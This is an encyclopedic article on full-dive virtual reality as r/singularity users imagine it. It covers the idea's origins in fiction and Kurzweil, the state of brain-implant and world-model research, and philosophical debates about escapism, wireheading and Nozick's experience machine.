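# Full-dive virtual reality (FDVR) as r/singularity's picture of life after AGI

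## What is FDVR, and where did the idea come from?

Full-dive virtual reality (FDVR) is a hypothetical technology that would place a person inside a simulated world by working directly on the brain. It would supply touch, smell, taste and balance as well as sight and sound. It would also read the person's intentions from the brain, so that deciding to walk would move a simulated body while the real one lay still. The idea came from science fiction and futurist forecasting. The abbreviation is now used mostly on r/singularity, a large Reddit forum where some users treat FDVR as the best thing that advanced AI could give them.

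A headset does much less than full dive. University of Rochester Libraries' *Haptic Immersion vs Full Dive* defines ordinary virtual reality by the images and sounds that reach a person wearing one. The wearer's other senses still respond to the real room, so they feel the sofa and their inner ear registers that they aren't falling. VR & AR Wiki's *FIVR*, an article on "full-immersion virtual reality", likewise notes that users notice the headset, feel the outside world through their skin and know when they are not really moving. Gloves that press on the fingers and treadmills that roll in every direction can make the experience more immersive, but they work from outside the body.

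Full dive would have to block the nerve signals from the user's eyes, skin and inner ear and replace them with simulated ones. It would also have to intercept the brain's commands to the muscles and send them to the simulation; otherwise, a user who swung a sword in the game would also swing their real arm. Dreaming is the closest natural equivalent, since the sleeping brain creates a world while the muscles stay mostly slack. A poster in the futurist forum thread *Virtual Reality (VR) and Full-Immersion Virtual Reality (FIVR)* argued that a controllable lucid dream differs from full dive mainly in that the dreamer cannot start it at will, though the same poster called this an extreme simplification.

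Fans make the same distinction. One r/singularity user asked for a brain-computer interface (BCI, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both) that "fools all of your senses, not just the eyes". PulseAugur's aggregator page *AI Acceleration Fuels Speculation on Immersive Virtual Reality Timelines* reproduces the post.

### The forum and its vocabulary

The forum takes its name from the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and changes civilization in ways no one can predict. The argument for it comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Kurzweil (2005)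 quotes Good's passage and traces the word "singularity" from mathematics, where it marks a quantity that grows past any finite limit, to the physics of black holes and then to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote of a "technological singularity" in a 1983 magazine article.

AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. The next stage is ASI, artificial superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any person. The forum's sidebar describes a community that studies the creation of superintelligence, expects it in the near future and believes that people should act deliberately to make sure it benefits humanity. This statement of purpose does not mention virtual reality.

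The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*, a directory listing with figures that run to November 2026, puts the subreddit's membership at roughly 4.0 million. Most members joined recently. About 42,000 people joined in 2021, compared with 1.6 million in 2023 and 1.8 million in 2024, the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Growth has since dropped to a few hundred thousand a year. The listing has no figure for 2022, so some of the 2023 increase may belong to that year. Subscribing takes only one click, and the total doesn't show how many members care about FDVR.

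### The device from fiction

The idea is older than the electronic computer. Laurence Manning's story *The Man Who Awoke* (1933) described FDVR without using the name. Its volunteers have themselves wired to a machine that replaces sight, touch and the other senses with electrical signals, and they live out a life of their own choosing. Two years later, Stanley Weinbaum imagined a wearable version in *Pygmalion's Spectacles*. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), the Polish writer Stanisław Lem speculated about it as a real technology, which he called "phantomatics".

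The word "dive" came through stories about online games. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *VRMMORPG* (virtual reality massively multiplayer online role-playing game) entry lists English-language ancestors of the genre. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), hackers plug their minds into a data network, and Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992) has a persistent virtual city, the Metaverse. *Star Trek: The Next Generation* has the holodeck, a room that simulates places without any link to the brain. Tad Williams's *Otherland* novels, from 1996, came closest to the genre, with players who could not get out.

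These works mostly lacked game mechanics such as levels, character classes, guilds, and monsters to beat at the end of each stage, which Japanese writers made central. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction treats .hack, which began in 2002 and includes animation and video games, as the first major franchise to define the genre. Its story is about a player who cannot log out of an online fantasy game called The World.

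*Sword Art Online* made the genre popular. Reki Kawahara wrote the first volume for a publisher's competition, exceeded the page limit and put the story on his website in 2002. Print editions began in 2009 and an animated series in 2012. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction credits the work with coining "full dive". The term may date from the web version, because the fan-written Sword Art Online Wiki's *FullDive* notes that only that version mentions a "nerve direct linkage environment system", which a full dive required.

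The device in the story is the NerveGear, a helmet that covers the head and face. According to the Sword Art Online Wiki, it redirects the signals that the brain sends to the body and emits waves that stimulate the five senses. The player lies down, speaks a start-up phrase and wakes in the game. Kawahara never has to explain how waves from a helmet could produce the taste of bread, and the term "full dive" has lacked that explanation ever since.

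The NerveGear also kills people. In the story, ten thousand players log in to a new game on 6 November 2022 and find they cannot leave. The inventor tells them they must clear all hundred floors of a floating castle to get out. If a player dies in the game, or if someone outside pulls the helmet off, its microwave transmitter destroys the player's brain. At face value, the story is a warning about handing your senses to a machine someone else controls. Fans who ask for a NerveGear want the device without the killing, which can seem like a misreading of the story.

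But the series partly encourages this response, because it condemns one man's abuse of the technology while presenting the technology itself more and more favorably. Kawahara has said that he wanted to show online games in a good light and did not regard them as a social ill or an escape from life. After the disaster, his characters voluntarily return to full dive with a successor helmet that uses weaker waves and logs the user out if blood pressure or brain activity becomes abnormal. A later machine houses terminally ill patients. Another builds its world from memories instead of computer graphics and speeds up the user's sense of time, so that the hero lives two hundred years in about two weeks.

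Palmer Luckey founded Oculus, the company whose Rift headset revived consumer virtual reality. In *If you die in the game, you die in real life*, a blog post published on the date of the fictional disaster, Luckey (2022) recalls that the show's fourth episode aired in Japan just as Oculus began raising money on Kickstarter for its first developer headset. Japan became the company's second-largest market. He writes that thousands of people contacted him to ask whether he had seen the show and when he would make the NerveGear real. He also thinks Oculus helped the show by making a story conceived when virtual reality was a dead technology suddenly look plausible.

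Luckey is a fan (the first Oculus office had a mural of the show's hero) and gives no sales figures, so his claim of a "meaningful impact" on sales remains an insider's impression. Other sources confirm the enthusiasm. In about 2013, a newcomer who had heard of the Rift a few months after watching the series posted *"Sword Art Online" has me wondering* on the Oculus forum, asking whether something like the NerveGear was possible and how far off it was. The trade site Road to VR reported in *Oculus VR Showing Sword Art Online Demo for the Oculus Rift* that the company took a demo based on the series, including the show's loading sequence, to Anime Expo, a fan convention. According to the VR & AR Wiki, IBM tested a *Sword Art Online* game in 2016 with a Rift, motion sensors and scanned avatars of the players.

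None of that was full dive. Luckey had fixed three explosive charges to a headset, wired them to fire when a game-over screen flashed red, and kept it as office art. He joked that he was halfway to a true NerveGear because he had worked out the half that kills the user, and wrote that the other half was still many years away.

### Kurzweil's forecast

The other source of the idea is a prediction older than *Sword Art Online*. In July 2000 Kurzweil said at SIGGRAPH, the main computer graphics conference, that people would spend most of their time in virtual reality during the twenty-first century. *The Human Machine Merger* (Kurzweil, 2001), the published version of the talk, grants that the natural world is endearing but argues that people can create a more interesting one, which will grow steadily more compelling and realistic.

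*The Singularity Is Near* supplied the mechanism. Kurzweil wrote that nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell, would interact with neurons to create "virtual reality from within the nervous system". In the book's scenario for 2030, they travel through the capillaries and settle beside every connection that brings signals in from the senses. The nanobots do nothing when the user wants ordinary reality. When the user wants a virtual world, they replace the real inputs with the signals that the virtual body would send. When the user tries to move, they keep the real limbs still, move the virtual ones instead, and adjust the sense of balance to match. Kawahara's device works in nearly the same way, but uses a helmet.

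Kurzweil also described much of what people now imagine doing in FDVR. Users would change bodies at will, appear as one person to their parents and another to a partner, and choose among millions of artificial companions. He expected designing virtual environments to become a profession. He wrote that as these environments came to rival reality in detail and believability, "our experiences will increasingly take place in virtual environments".

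Kurzweil predicted virtual environments for sight and hearing in the 2010s and for all the senses during the 2020s. Headsets did bring something like the first to consumers, although he had expected glasses and contact lenses that project images onto the retina. The date for all the senses has slipped, and his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), puts the nanobots that connect people directly to virtual worlds in the 2030s, according to *Robots in your veins*, a skeptical review in Business Standard.

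The order of events matters more than the delay. Kurzweil expected full immersion well before the singularity, which he put around 2045, as one step in a gradual merger of people with their machines. He expected engineers to know which signals to send because they would have reverse engineered the brain. He did not describe a finished paradise that a superintelligence would provide after the singularity.

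He also saw the problem that drives Kawahara's plot, that a user might be unable to leave. In one of his book's invented conversations, he reassures a worried guest that leaving a bad virtual experience is like hanging up a telephone. A woman from 2004 replies that this is true only while the user still controls the software. He agrees that people need to be concerned about that, and the conversation then turns to therapy and sex.

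### How the two lines met

Kurzweil's phrase was "full-immersion virtual reality", which futurists shortened to FIVR, while *Sword Art Online* fans said "full dive". By the mid-2010s, people had begun to use the two terms together. A 29 December 2016 edit to XinReality, an encyclopedia of virtual reality, explains FIVR and adds that people also call the deepest level of immersion "Full dive VR" (FDVR), a direct connection between brain and computer that goes beyond headsets. It mentions nanotechnology as the likely final step. It also describes a "mobile" full dive, in which sensors track the user's real movements, as well as the motionless kind found in fiction. The article's current version, on the VR & AR Wiki, both cites a Kurzweil video on nanobots and describes IBM's *Sword Art Online* test.

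Ordinary fans mixed fiction and futurism more casually. *How close are we to Full Dive VR?*, a 2021 post on the forum of the gaming company Razer, explained the term by listing *Sword Art Online*, *The Matrix* and the singularity together, and ruled out headsets and glasses.

Nobody has established who first wrote "FDVR" on r/singularity. In a December 2022 thread, *when ai automates all the jobs what are you going to do*, one user hoped for fully immersive games made just for them, with a plot that responds to the player's stress and excitement, and another replied with the words "full dive vr". In a post of 21 January 2024, a user argued that enthusiasts should stop waiting for a brain interface that might be fifty to a hundred years away and settle for excellent headsets, gloves and treadmills. The user wrote "FDVR" without defining it, which suggests that readers already knew the abbreviation,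 so the forum's first use is probably earlier.

r/singularity did not coin the abbreviation, but it seems to have become the main place where people use it. In *Thoughts on FDVR*, the blogger vatsadev noticed that only r/singularity seemed to use the term and that direct searches for it always led back there. The post is undated, but it mentions Sora, the video generator OpenAI announced in February 2024. The 2016 wiki edit shows that "only" is too strong, but the observation is still useful as a record of what a curious outsider found when searching for the term. The post also usefully notes that the blogger had never heard a professor claim to be working toward FDVR, even as a distant goal.

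vatsadev liked the idea and sketched a version without surgery: headsets, spatial sound, machines that generate smells, pressure suits, and floor tiles that move under the feet. By the stricter definition that is a very good headset with accessories, though the blogger called it FDVR or "Proto-FDVR". The forum's own recipe struck the blogger as insane. It called for ASI, nanobots and a "Neuro Cortex Chip". The nanobots are recognizably Kurzweil's and "full dive" is Kawahara's, but the superintelligence has moved to the front of the list, as the thing that would make the rest possible.

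## What do its users hope for, and what would AI have to supply?

The fullest record of these hopes is the December 2022 thread on what people will do once AI has automated all jobs. It has 44 direct answers, 43 of them still readable. The table counts what the answers mention, and many appear in more than one row.

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Art, music, writing, crafts and other making | about 10 |
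| Virtual or simulated worlds | 9 |
| Family, including having children | 9 |
| AI companions or sex robots | 4 |
| Travel on Earth | 4 |
| Space | 2 |
| Poverty, or no abundance to live on | 2 |

Nine of the answers, about a fifth, mention virtual worlds, and one of those is a joke about already living in a simulation. The rest range from fishing and sleep to joining a monastery.

The gamer who wanted a plot that follows the player's stress had the brutal *Warhammer 40,000* universe in mind. The original poster called it about the worst possible setting for full dive. The gamer replied that the game's AI would monitor various measurements and turn down the gore before anyone lost their sanity. Another user asked for a *Star Wars* world and thought that a good enough BCI, combined with AI, could let a player physically feel the Force. People who replied added Pokémon and Middle-earth, where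 one hoped to smoke a joint with hobbits. Someone else's list began with unlimited virtual food, sodas and sweets.

One user expected complex worlds where a person could spend years, and also wanted more time with family. The user wrote "FDVR" without explaining it, so the abbreviation was in use on the forum by the end of 2022. The original poster agreed that full dive would be fun, then said much the same about a wife and children. The wishes for AI companions were more solitary. One man planned to fall in love with an AI woman who would be smarter than he was, more loyal than his dog, and able to advise him on his health and finances.

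This evidence comes from a single thread that invited pleasant answers, so it can't stand in for a survey. When a user asked why people whose labor nobody needs should expect abundance, the original poster asked for "fluff and warm fuzzies" instead. The user's objection ended with a score of zero, while an answer consisting of the word "gaming" three times scored 24, the highest of any readable answer.

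By 2026 the forum's users were asking different questions. In the June 2026 post that PulseAugur reproduces, a user assumes that full dive is appealing and asks only when it will arrive, given "the current acceleration of AI". The objection about abundance had become a separate debate. The Lurk Report's *The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem*, a newsletter's review of one month on r/singularity, describes a thread on universal basic income that turned into a fight about ownership.

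### What has to go right

The dream depends on a sequence of events. The opening post of *Will Full Dive VR cause the real world to be abandoned*, a thread on the gaming forum Smogon, describes a future in which AGI comes out in about twenty years, people no longer need to work, and everybody may stay at home in full dive. This would require an economy that supports people without jobs, medicine that keeps them alive long enough, a working brain interface, and AI that can build and populate the worlds.

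Automation can free people's time without replacing their wages, which would leave the unemployed with time for FDVR but no means of buying it. One commenter in the December 2022 thread expected to be poor "unless I manage to hold some equity", and a Smogon user objected that many people couldn't afford full dive. If jobs survive, people could use FDVR in the evenings but not live in it full-time.

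Life extension matters mainly because full-dive VR may be slow to arrive. A user who is forty now would need life extension to use full-dive VR if it were fifty years away. If it came within a decade, most users could do without life extension, although a body that lies still for months would need feeding, exercise and medical care.

Without the brain interface, users would get better headsets, but they could not taste the virtual sweets. This would disappoint some users less than others. The user who wrote the sceptical post of January 2024 thought that a motion platform and an expensive headset already gave players of flight and racing games something like full dive.

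Without AI, even a perfect interface could only connect people to worlds that game studios had built. No studio could employ enough writers to give each customer a private story and revise it as their pulse changed. The worlds also need characters who can hold a conversation and respond to things no designer anticipated.

Most of the other 34 answers in the December 2022 thread depend on very little of this. People who want to paint, hike or see more of their parents need time, money and reasonable health, and they could have nearly everything they asked for even if full dive never works.

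### Reading the brain and writing to it

Engineers are much further along with reading a user's intentions from the brain than with writing sensations into it. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, has one system that lets people move a cursor by thought and another that lets people talk after losing their speech. The company's last published count was 21 participants, in January 2026, according to AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight*. Researchers have also tried brain control in virtual settings. *How different immersive environments affect intracortical brain computer interfaces* describes work with two men with spinal cord injuries, each with two 96-electrode arrays in the brain area that commands movement.

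To produce a sensation, surgeons place fine electrodes in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and researchers send small pulses of current through them. In the area that handles touch, a pulse produces a feeling at a particular place on the body, usually the hand. In the visual area, it produces a phosphene, a spot of light that seems to hang in space. *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. The human touch studies it tabulates had between one and three participants each.

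One of the most ambitious studies, *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation* (Verbaarschot, Karapetyan and colleagues, 2025), let three men whose injuries had affected all four limbs design the sensations. Each man saw a cat, an apple, a towel, a key or a piece of toast on a tablet. As he touched the picture with his left hand, three electrodes in his brain sent pulses in turn, so that a feeling moved across his right hand. He adjusted four properties of the pulses, without knowing which control did what, until the feeling suited the object.

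The researchers then replayed the sensations without the pictures and asked the men to name the object. The men did better than chance, but not by much. A statistical classifier that saw only the pulse settings picked the right object 34% and 37% of the time for two of the men, when guessing would give 20%, and did no better than guessing for the third. The men's own scores were very similar to the classifier's. The experiment shows that a few electrodes can suggest the difference between a cat and a key, which is far short of the feel of a whole body in a world full of objects.

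Artificial touch also fades. Hu and colleagues report that a sensation may disappear in less than a minute under continuous stimulation. Natural touch fades too, which is why people forget they are wearing socks, but someone holding a sword in FDVR would notice if they stopped feeling it.

The long-term record is encouraging but small. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, a review from October 2026, summarizes a study that followed five people with touch implants for between two and ten years. In 53 cases a sensation outlasted the stimulation, once for nine and a half minutes, but none of these sensations was painful. The implant still worked in the person with ten years of use. The five people received 623 hours of stimulation in total. A full-dive user who stayed in for a month would exceed that, and according to the review, the data do not establish a safe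 level for continuous use.

Vision is cruder. In a Spanish trial called CORTIVIS, a woman who had been blind for sixteen years received an array of 96 electrodes, 88 of which produced phosphenes. According to *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*, she learned to recognize some letters and could locate objects, and surgeons removed the array after six months as planned. The first two recipients of the Intracortical Visual Prosthesis (ICVP), developed in Chicago, had 400 and 512 electrodes. The third, whose surgery the hospital announced in October 2026, has 544. According to Laws (2026), in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*, the team compares the result to looking at the world through the holes of a kitchen colander. The device cannot show recipients their family's faces or replace a cane. Hu and colleagues conclude that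 no one has yet achieved stable, general perception of images by this route.

Stimulating the visual cortex can also cause seizures. Stephan, Troyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing*, count 40 people known to have had such implants. Stimulation caused seizures in eight of them, one of whom died. These figures are historical, and the team thinks weak stimulation is safe enough without constant brain-wave monitoring. But the first two ICVP recipients both had some seizure activity, and the researchers recognized the second case only days later.

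Unexpected results can also be welcome. *The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) describes a man in a visual implant trial who had been blind for more than three years. Two days after surgery, as testing began, he started to see light and movement with his own eyes, and he could eventually read large letters. Much of the improvement remained eighteen months after surgeons removed the implant. This is a single case without a settled explanation, but it suggests that no one can yet predict much about what these pulses do.

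The volunteers with visual implants were blind, so unlike full dive, the implants did not have to block normal sight. Taste, smell and balance would each need their own solution.

### Generated worlds

The software is closer to ready than the implant. World models are AI systems that generate an environment while the user moves through it. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turned a written description into a 720p world running at 24 frames a second. A user could explore it for a few minutes and type in changes such as new weather, and the system retained places for about a minute after they went out of view. These figures are more than a year old, so they are best read as a minimum.

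A 720p frame contains about 920,000 pixels, or roughly 1,700 for every electrode in the latest ICVP recipient. The comparison is loose, because the brain does not see in pixels, but it shows that Genie 3 could already generate far more visual detail than any implant could deliver.

The remaining gaps are long-term consistency and the other senses. A person who hopes to spend years in a world needs it to preserve what happened last spring, so a few minutes of consistency is not enough. A generated picture of toast also doesn't include its feel or taste, so a full-dive world model would have to produce those signals too, in sync with the image. vatsadev expects full dive to need so much computing that it would run on remote servers long before it ran at home, with network delay as a possible problem.

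The adaptive plot may be the easiest wish to grant. A wristband can track a player's pulse, and an AI storyteller could respond to it without any implant.

### How much of the wait could ASI remove?

Future Timeline, a website of dated predictions, listed full-immersion virtual reality for 2039, largely because of Kurzweil's forecast. In *Virtual Reality (VR) and Full-Immersion Virtual Reality (FIVR)*, the site's administrator called that date highly unlikely and announced a rewrite. The administrator argued that, on the current trend in miniaturization, computers would not shrink to the size of blood cells until the late 2040s, and that someone would then have to make vast numbers of them and coordinate them inside a brain. The administrator expected experiments on mice or primates by 2040 to 2050, and doubted that many people would choose an invasive procedure when they could buy good headsets.

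The r/singularity sceptic of January 2024 gave a longer estimate, 50 to 100 years, for a different reason. The sceptic argued that human testing would hold the technology back, because most countries would consider it unethical to put experimental implants into people with no medical need for them. The technology could therefore advance only as fast as medicine allowed.

Believers answer that these estimates assume human researchers. One user in the December 2022 thread reasoned that an AI able to replace every job would very likely lead to some form of FDVR. Even a doubter on the Future Timeline forum, who could not see full dive arriving within twenty years, made an exception for AGI by adding "barring AGI".

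AI could plausibly speed up some of the work behind the delay. Stephan and colleagues measured the current needed to produce a phosphene for 2,030 combinations of electrode and pulse setting, repeating some measurements up to 55 times over nearly three years. A good model of the visual cortex could replace much of that trial and error. AI could plausibly speed up work on electrode materials too. The silicon in common electrodes is millions of times stiffer than brain tissue, so the implant rubs against its surroundings and scar tissue forms around it. Hu and colleagues describe softer electrodes and electrodes containing living cells as possible remedies that still need long-term proof.

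Other delays come from the patients' bodies. The ICVP project began in 2000 and carried out its operations in 2022, 2024 and 2026. The first two recipients each had a month to recover before testing, and the protocol required a two-month break after any seizure. Somebody has to live with the electrodes for ten years to show what ten years of stimulation does to a brain. An ASI might predict the result from a simulation, but doctors and regulators would want evidence that its predictions about human brains are accurate, and the first such evidence would have to come from people.

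Regulatory approval can add a wait after the engineering is done. Neuralink's Blindsight is meant to send camera images to the visual cortex. In June 2025 Musk promised the first human implants within six to twelve months, but that period passed without one. *Elon Musk says Neuralink's Blindsight device is ready to restore sight* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he described the device as ready from an engineering standpoint and waiting for regulators. On 3 December he said the first implant was coming soon (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*). Musk has an interest in blaming the regulator, and his own dates have slipped. But if he is right that the engineering is ready, a cleverer engineer would not have made the device arrive any sooner.

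The believers' best hope is that ASI finds a way to reach the senses without opening the skull, which would remove the surgery and probably much of the risk. No one has yet conceived such a device, so no one can say when it would arrive. The sceptic's estimate of 50 to 100 years is no more reliable, because it isn't based on any calculation in the post and doesn't account for faster research. If AI did the laboratory work almost instantly, the wait might shrink to the time needed to run several human trials in succession, which is years and possibly a couple of decades.

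The ethical part of the sceptic's argument holds up better than the number. A blind volunteer may reasonably accept brain surgery and some risk of seizures in return for seeing a few points of light. A healthy person who wants to visit Middle-earth has much less to gain from an early device and could lose their sight. One Future Timeline poster, who did not expect full dive before the 2060s, predicted that implants would go to people who cannot see long before anyone used them for games, and so far that has been the case.

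## Is it escapism or wireheading?

Critics of FDVR accuse its fans of running away from their lives, of wanting partners who can't refuse them, and of wanting a drug. Some r/singularity users also worry about escapism. In a January 2023 post, one user thought that if AI were combined with virtual reality, most people would "plug in to their perfect worlds" and abandon their boring realities. AI would feed each of them endless content that matched their tastes, and would change it just before they got bored. The user found this "quite scary" but did not insult anyone who might want it. A novelist who replied was eager to use the same combination to build places that readers could explore. In the 2021 Razer post, on another forum, a user asked whether full dive would be an extinction-level event in which people abandoned the real world for good, or whether only about 5% of people would stay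 inside forever.

Artificial partners attract harsher comments. In *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against them, and a reader responded with a video about men in romantic relationships with sex dolls. Another reader thought better dolls might be good because they would "weed out this sort of self-obsessed narcissist from our gene pool". Someone answered that this would work until the technology got so good that almost everyone chose it.

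Some people who like the idea of FDVR also compare it to a drug. The blogger vatsadev, who sketched a version without surgery, also described a bad outcome called "dopamine hell".

Escapism and wireheading are different criticisms. Ribbonfarm's *On the Design of Escaped Realities* (2015) defines an escape as a deliberate entrance into a simpler reality, and Philosophy Now's *Is VR Meaningful Escapism* connects escapism with the wish to get away from pain, anxiety or boredom. A nurse who reads a detective novel on the train home is escaping in both senses, but she isn't wireheading, because her pleasure comes from following a story. Wireheading concerns how the pleasure is produced, so a person with an electrode in the right part of the brain could wirehead at their desk without escaping.

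### The lever and the electrode

The idea of wireheading goes back to a 1954 experiment by the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University. They implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever for a short burst of current. When the electrode was in certain areas, the rats pressed the lever for hours with no food or other reward, and they soon stopped once the current was turned off. In later experiments, rats crossed electrified grids to reach such a lever. Some rats that could eat for only an hour a day spent that hour pressing the lever instead and starved.

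A few people have had similar implants. In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a young man a button connected to electrodes in his brain. The man pressed it more than a thousand times in one three-hour session and protested when the staff disconnected him. He may not have enjoyed it, though. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that electrodes of this kind may make a person feel driven to press again without giving much pleasure.

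*Wireheading Done Right*, an essay that tries to make the best case for the practice, defines wireheads more broadly as beings who have changed their reward system to be happy all the time. It also says that the word tends to stop conversations. That is a fair warning for arguments about FDVR, since calling something wireheading does not explain what is wrong with it.

In principle, a full-dive device could act on the senses alone, without directly stimulating the reward system, and any pleasure would come from what the user saw and did. Whether FDVR amounts to wireheading therefore depends largely on how the virtual world is designed.

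### One voyage at five settings

At the hardest setting, sailing a small ship to a distant island in FDVR is no more wireheading than real sailing is. A physics simulation determines the weather, a dozen other people make up the crew, and everyone loses months of progress if the ship is wrecked. The user will spend many hours cold, bored or frightened. If they enjoy the voyage, it is because they have learned to sail and earned the crew's trust.

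If AI characters who can argue, quit or mutiny replace the crew, the voyage is lonelier. Some people will think this is a serious loss, but the user still has to sail well to arrive.

At the next setting, the software reads the user's pulse and eases the storm before they give up, much as the *Warhammer* fan hoped in December 2022. This is still fairly innocent, because a sailing instructor also picks a calm day for a beginner, and the user can still sink the ship with a bad enough decision.

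The charge of wireheading begins to apply when the software is designed only to keep the user pleased. In a sailing simulation, for example, storms arrive whenever the user's attention drops, and every one ends in a narrow escape. The crew admire the captain whatever the captain does. Good and hopeless sailors have equally triumphant voyages, because the software chooses events to produce a particular feeling, regardless of what the user does. The January 2023 post describes almost exactly this setting, with content that changes just before boredom sets in.

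The last setting is wireheading in the full sense. The device stimulates the reward system directly, so the user feels the satisfaction of reaching land without having gone anywhere, and would feel just as good if the sea disappeared.

A story in *Interpersonal Entanglement* shows how someone might drift from the fourth setting to the fifth. A friend told Yudkowsky that after the singularity he wanted to spend a million years having sex with "catgirls". Yudkowsky said he would get bored. The friend answered that he would modify his brain so that he didn't. Boredom limits how long a flattering world can hold someone's interest, and a user who removes the boredom no longer needs the world to be interesting at all. (The friend dropped the plan within a couple of years.)

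### Nozick's machine

The best-known argument against living in a simulation comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that would stimulate a person's brain to give them experiences they had programmed beforehand. They would think and feel they were writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached (passage reprinted in Rowland, 2017, *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*). Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life, and expected most people to refuse.

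Nozick was arguing against hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. If hedonism is true, a person who would feel better in the machine would be better off there. Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to enter the machine. First, people want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. Second, they want to be a certain kind of person, and he thought someone floating in a tank was neither brave nor kind. Third, the machine would confine them to a human-made reality. Church Life Journal's *technology is not the issue*, an essay on virtual reality, quotes the second and third reasons.

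The first two objections are much weaker against the hard voyage than against the tank. The voyage's user really does decide when to reef the sails and whether to stand by a frightened crewmate, and can fail to do so. The philosopher David Chalmers makes this reply in *Reality+* (2022), which argues that virtual worlds are real and that people can live good lives in them. He points out that virtual reality is usually open-ended, so its users make choices and can be genuinely courageous or kind.

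Nozick's third reason applies to every kind of FDVR, because people or their AI systems would have built all of it. Chalmers answers that many of us already live in cities, which are highly artificial. In *The Virtual Society*, a master's thesis at the University of Waikato, Rodley (2025) mostly agrees with Chalmers but doubts that this answer is enough, because a city dweller can still see the sky and a city affects other places in the same physical world.

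### What people choose when researchers ask

Researchers have tested whether people really refuse the machine, and the answer changes a great deal with the details. The Chronicle of Higher Education describes a reversed version of the question that Felipe De Brigard published in 2010. Dan Weijers tested Nozick's own version and several variants in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), and two more in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). Rowland also ran a variant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven that also offered people a pill.

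| Study | The choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Stay in a machine; nothing known about life outside | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay, or wake up in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay, or wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, 2013 | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Weijers, 2013 | Choose for a stranger who has lived half his life in a machine | 55% |
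| Rowland | The same stranger, equally happy either way | 10% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter a machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill | 53% |
| Weijers, 2018 | Enter a machine | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | Enter, when family and friends have all entered their own | 68% |

De Brigard asked students to imagine a stranger at the door who explains that their whole life has been a simulation and offers to unplug them. If people cared above all about reality, most should have accepted, at least in the version where their real life was in Monaco. De Brigard suggested that people prefer the life they already have, whether or not it is real. This is status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things to stay as they are. It would explain why people stay where they start, whether inside or outside a machine.

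De Brigard's samples were small, with 24 students for each version, so the 13% who preferred prison were three people. Basil Smith, a critic of the study, also pointed out that leaving the machine would mean losing everyone the students knew, which is a good reason to stay and has little to do with bias.

Weijers tried to remove the bias. In August 2012 he gave each student in four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing, one of seven versions of the scenario. Of the 79 students given Nozick's version, 66 preferred reality. In the version designed to be fairest, students advised a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had most of his best experiences there. A small majority of them chose the machine.

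The two versions differ by about 40 percentage points. Weijers later attributed only 12 of them to neutralizing the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing other distractions. These distractions matter because people often don't accept the terms of a thought experiment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who rejected Nozick's machine in Weijers's survey did so for reasons the scenario had ruled out, such as a fear that the machine would break down.

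Rowland objected that Boris's machine was also far more enjoyable than his real life, so someone could value reality and still think that so much extra pleasure outweighed it. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people recruited online chose reality for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result badly flawed because people could not answer that the lives were equally good. That seems too harsh, since Rowland asked everyone to explain their answer and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A better objection is that Boris gives up no happiness by choosing reality in this version, so even a person who thinks reality probably doesn't matter has a reason to pick it. The result shows that people give reality some weight, without showing how much.

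The pill helps separate wireheading from escapism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, so it is closer to the rats' lever than Nozick's tank is. Yet far more people accepted the pill than the tank, perhaps partly because pills are more familiar. But the result also suggests that many people mind losing contact with the real world more than they mind unearned pleasure.

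The people in that world seem to be a large part of what they would miss. In Weijers's 2018 surveys of Americans recruited online, 42% of 140 people said they would enter, compared with 68% of 101 when their family and friends had already left for machines of their own. Weijers also found that people who were more interested in virtual reality, or had felt more depressed in the past week, were more likely to enter the first machine. He tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number and called this part "fishing", so it is only weak evidence about who might find FDVR attractive.

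The machines in all these surveys differ from what most FDVR fans have asked for. They are usually permanent, and their users don't know they are inside. Someone who logs in after dinner with friends and logs out at midnight could still agree with the people who refused Nozick's tank.

### Who else is there, and what the user knows

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an experience machine is hard to judge without more detail. He asks whether you are alone in the simulated world, how wrong you are about that world and the real one, and whether you know you are in a machine.

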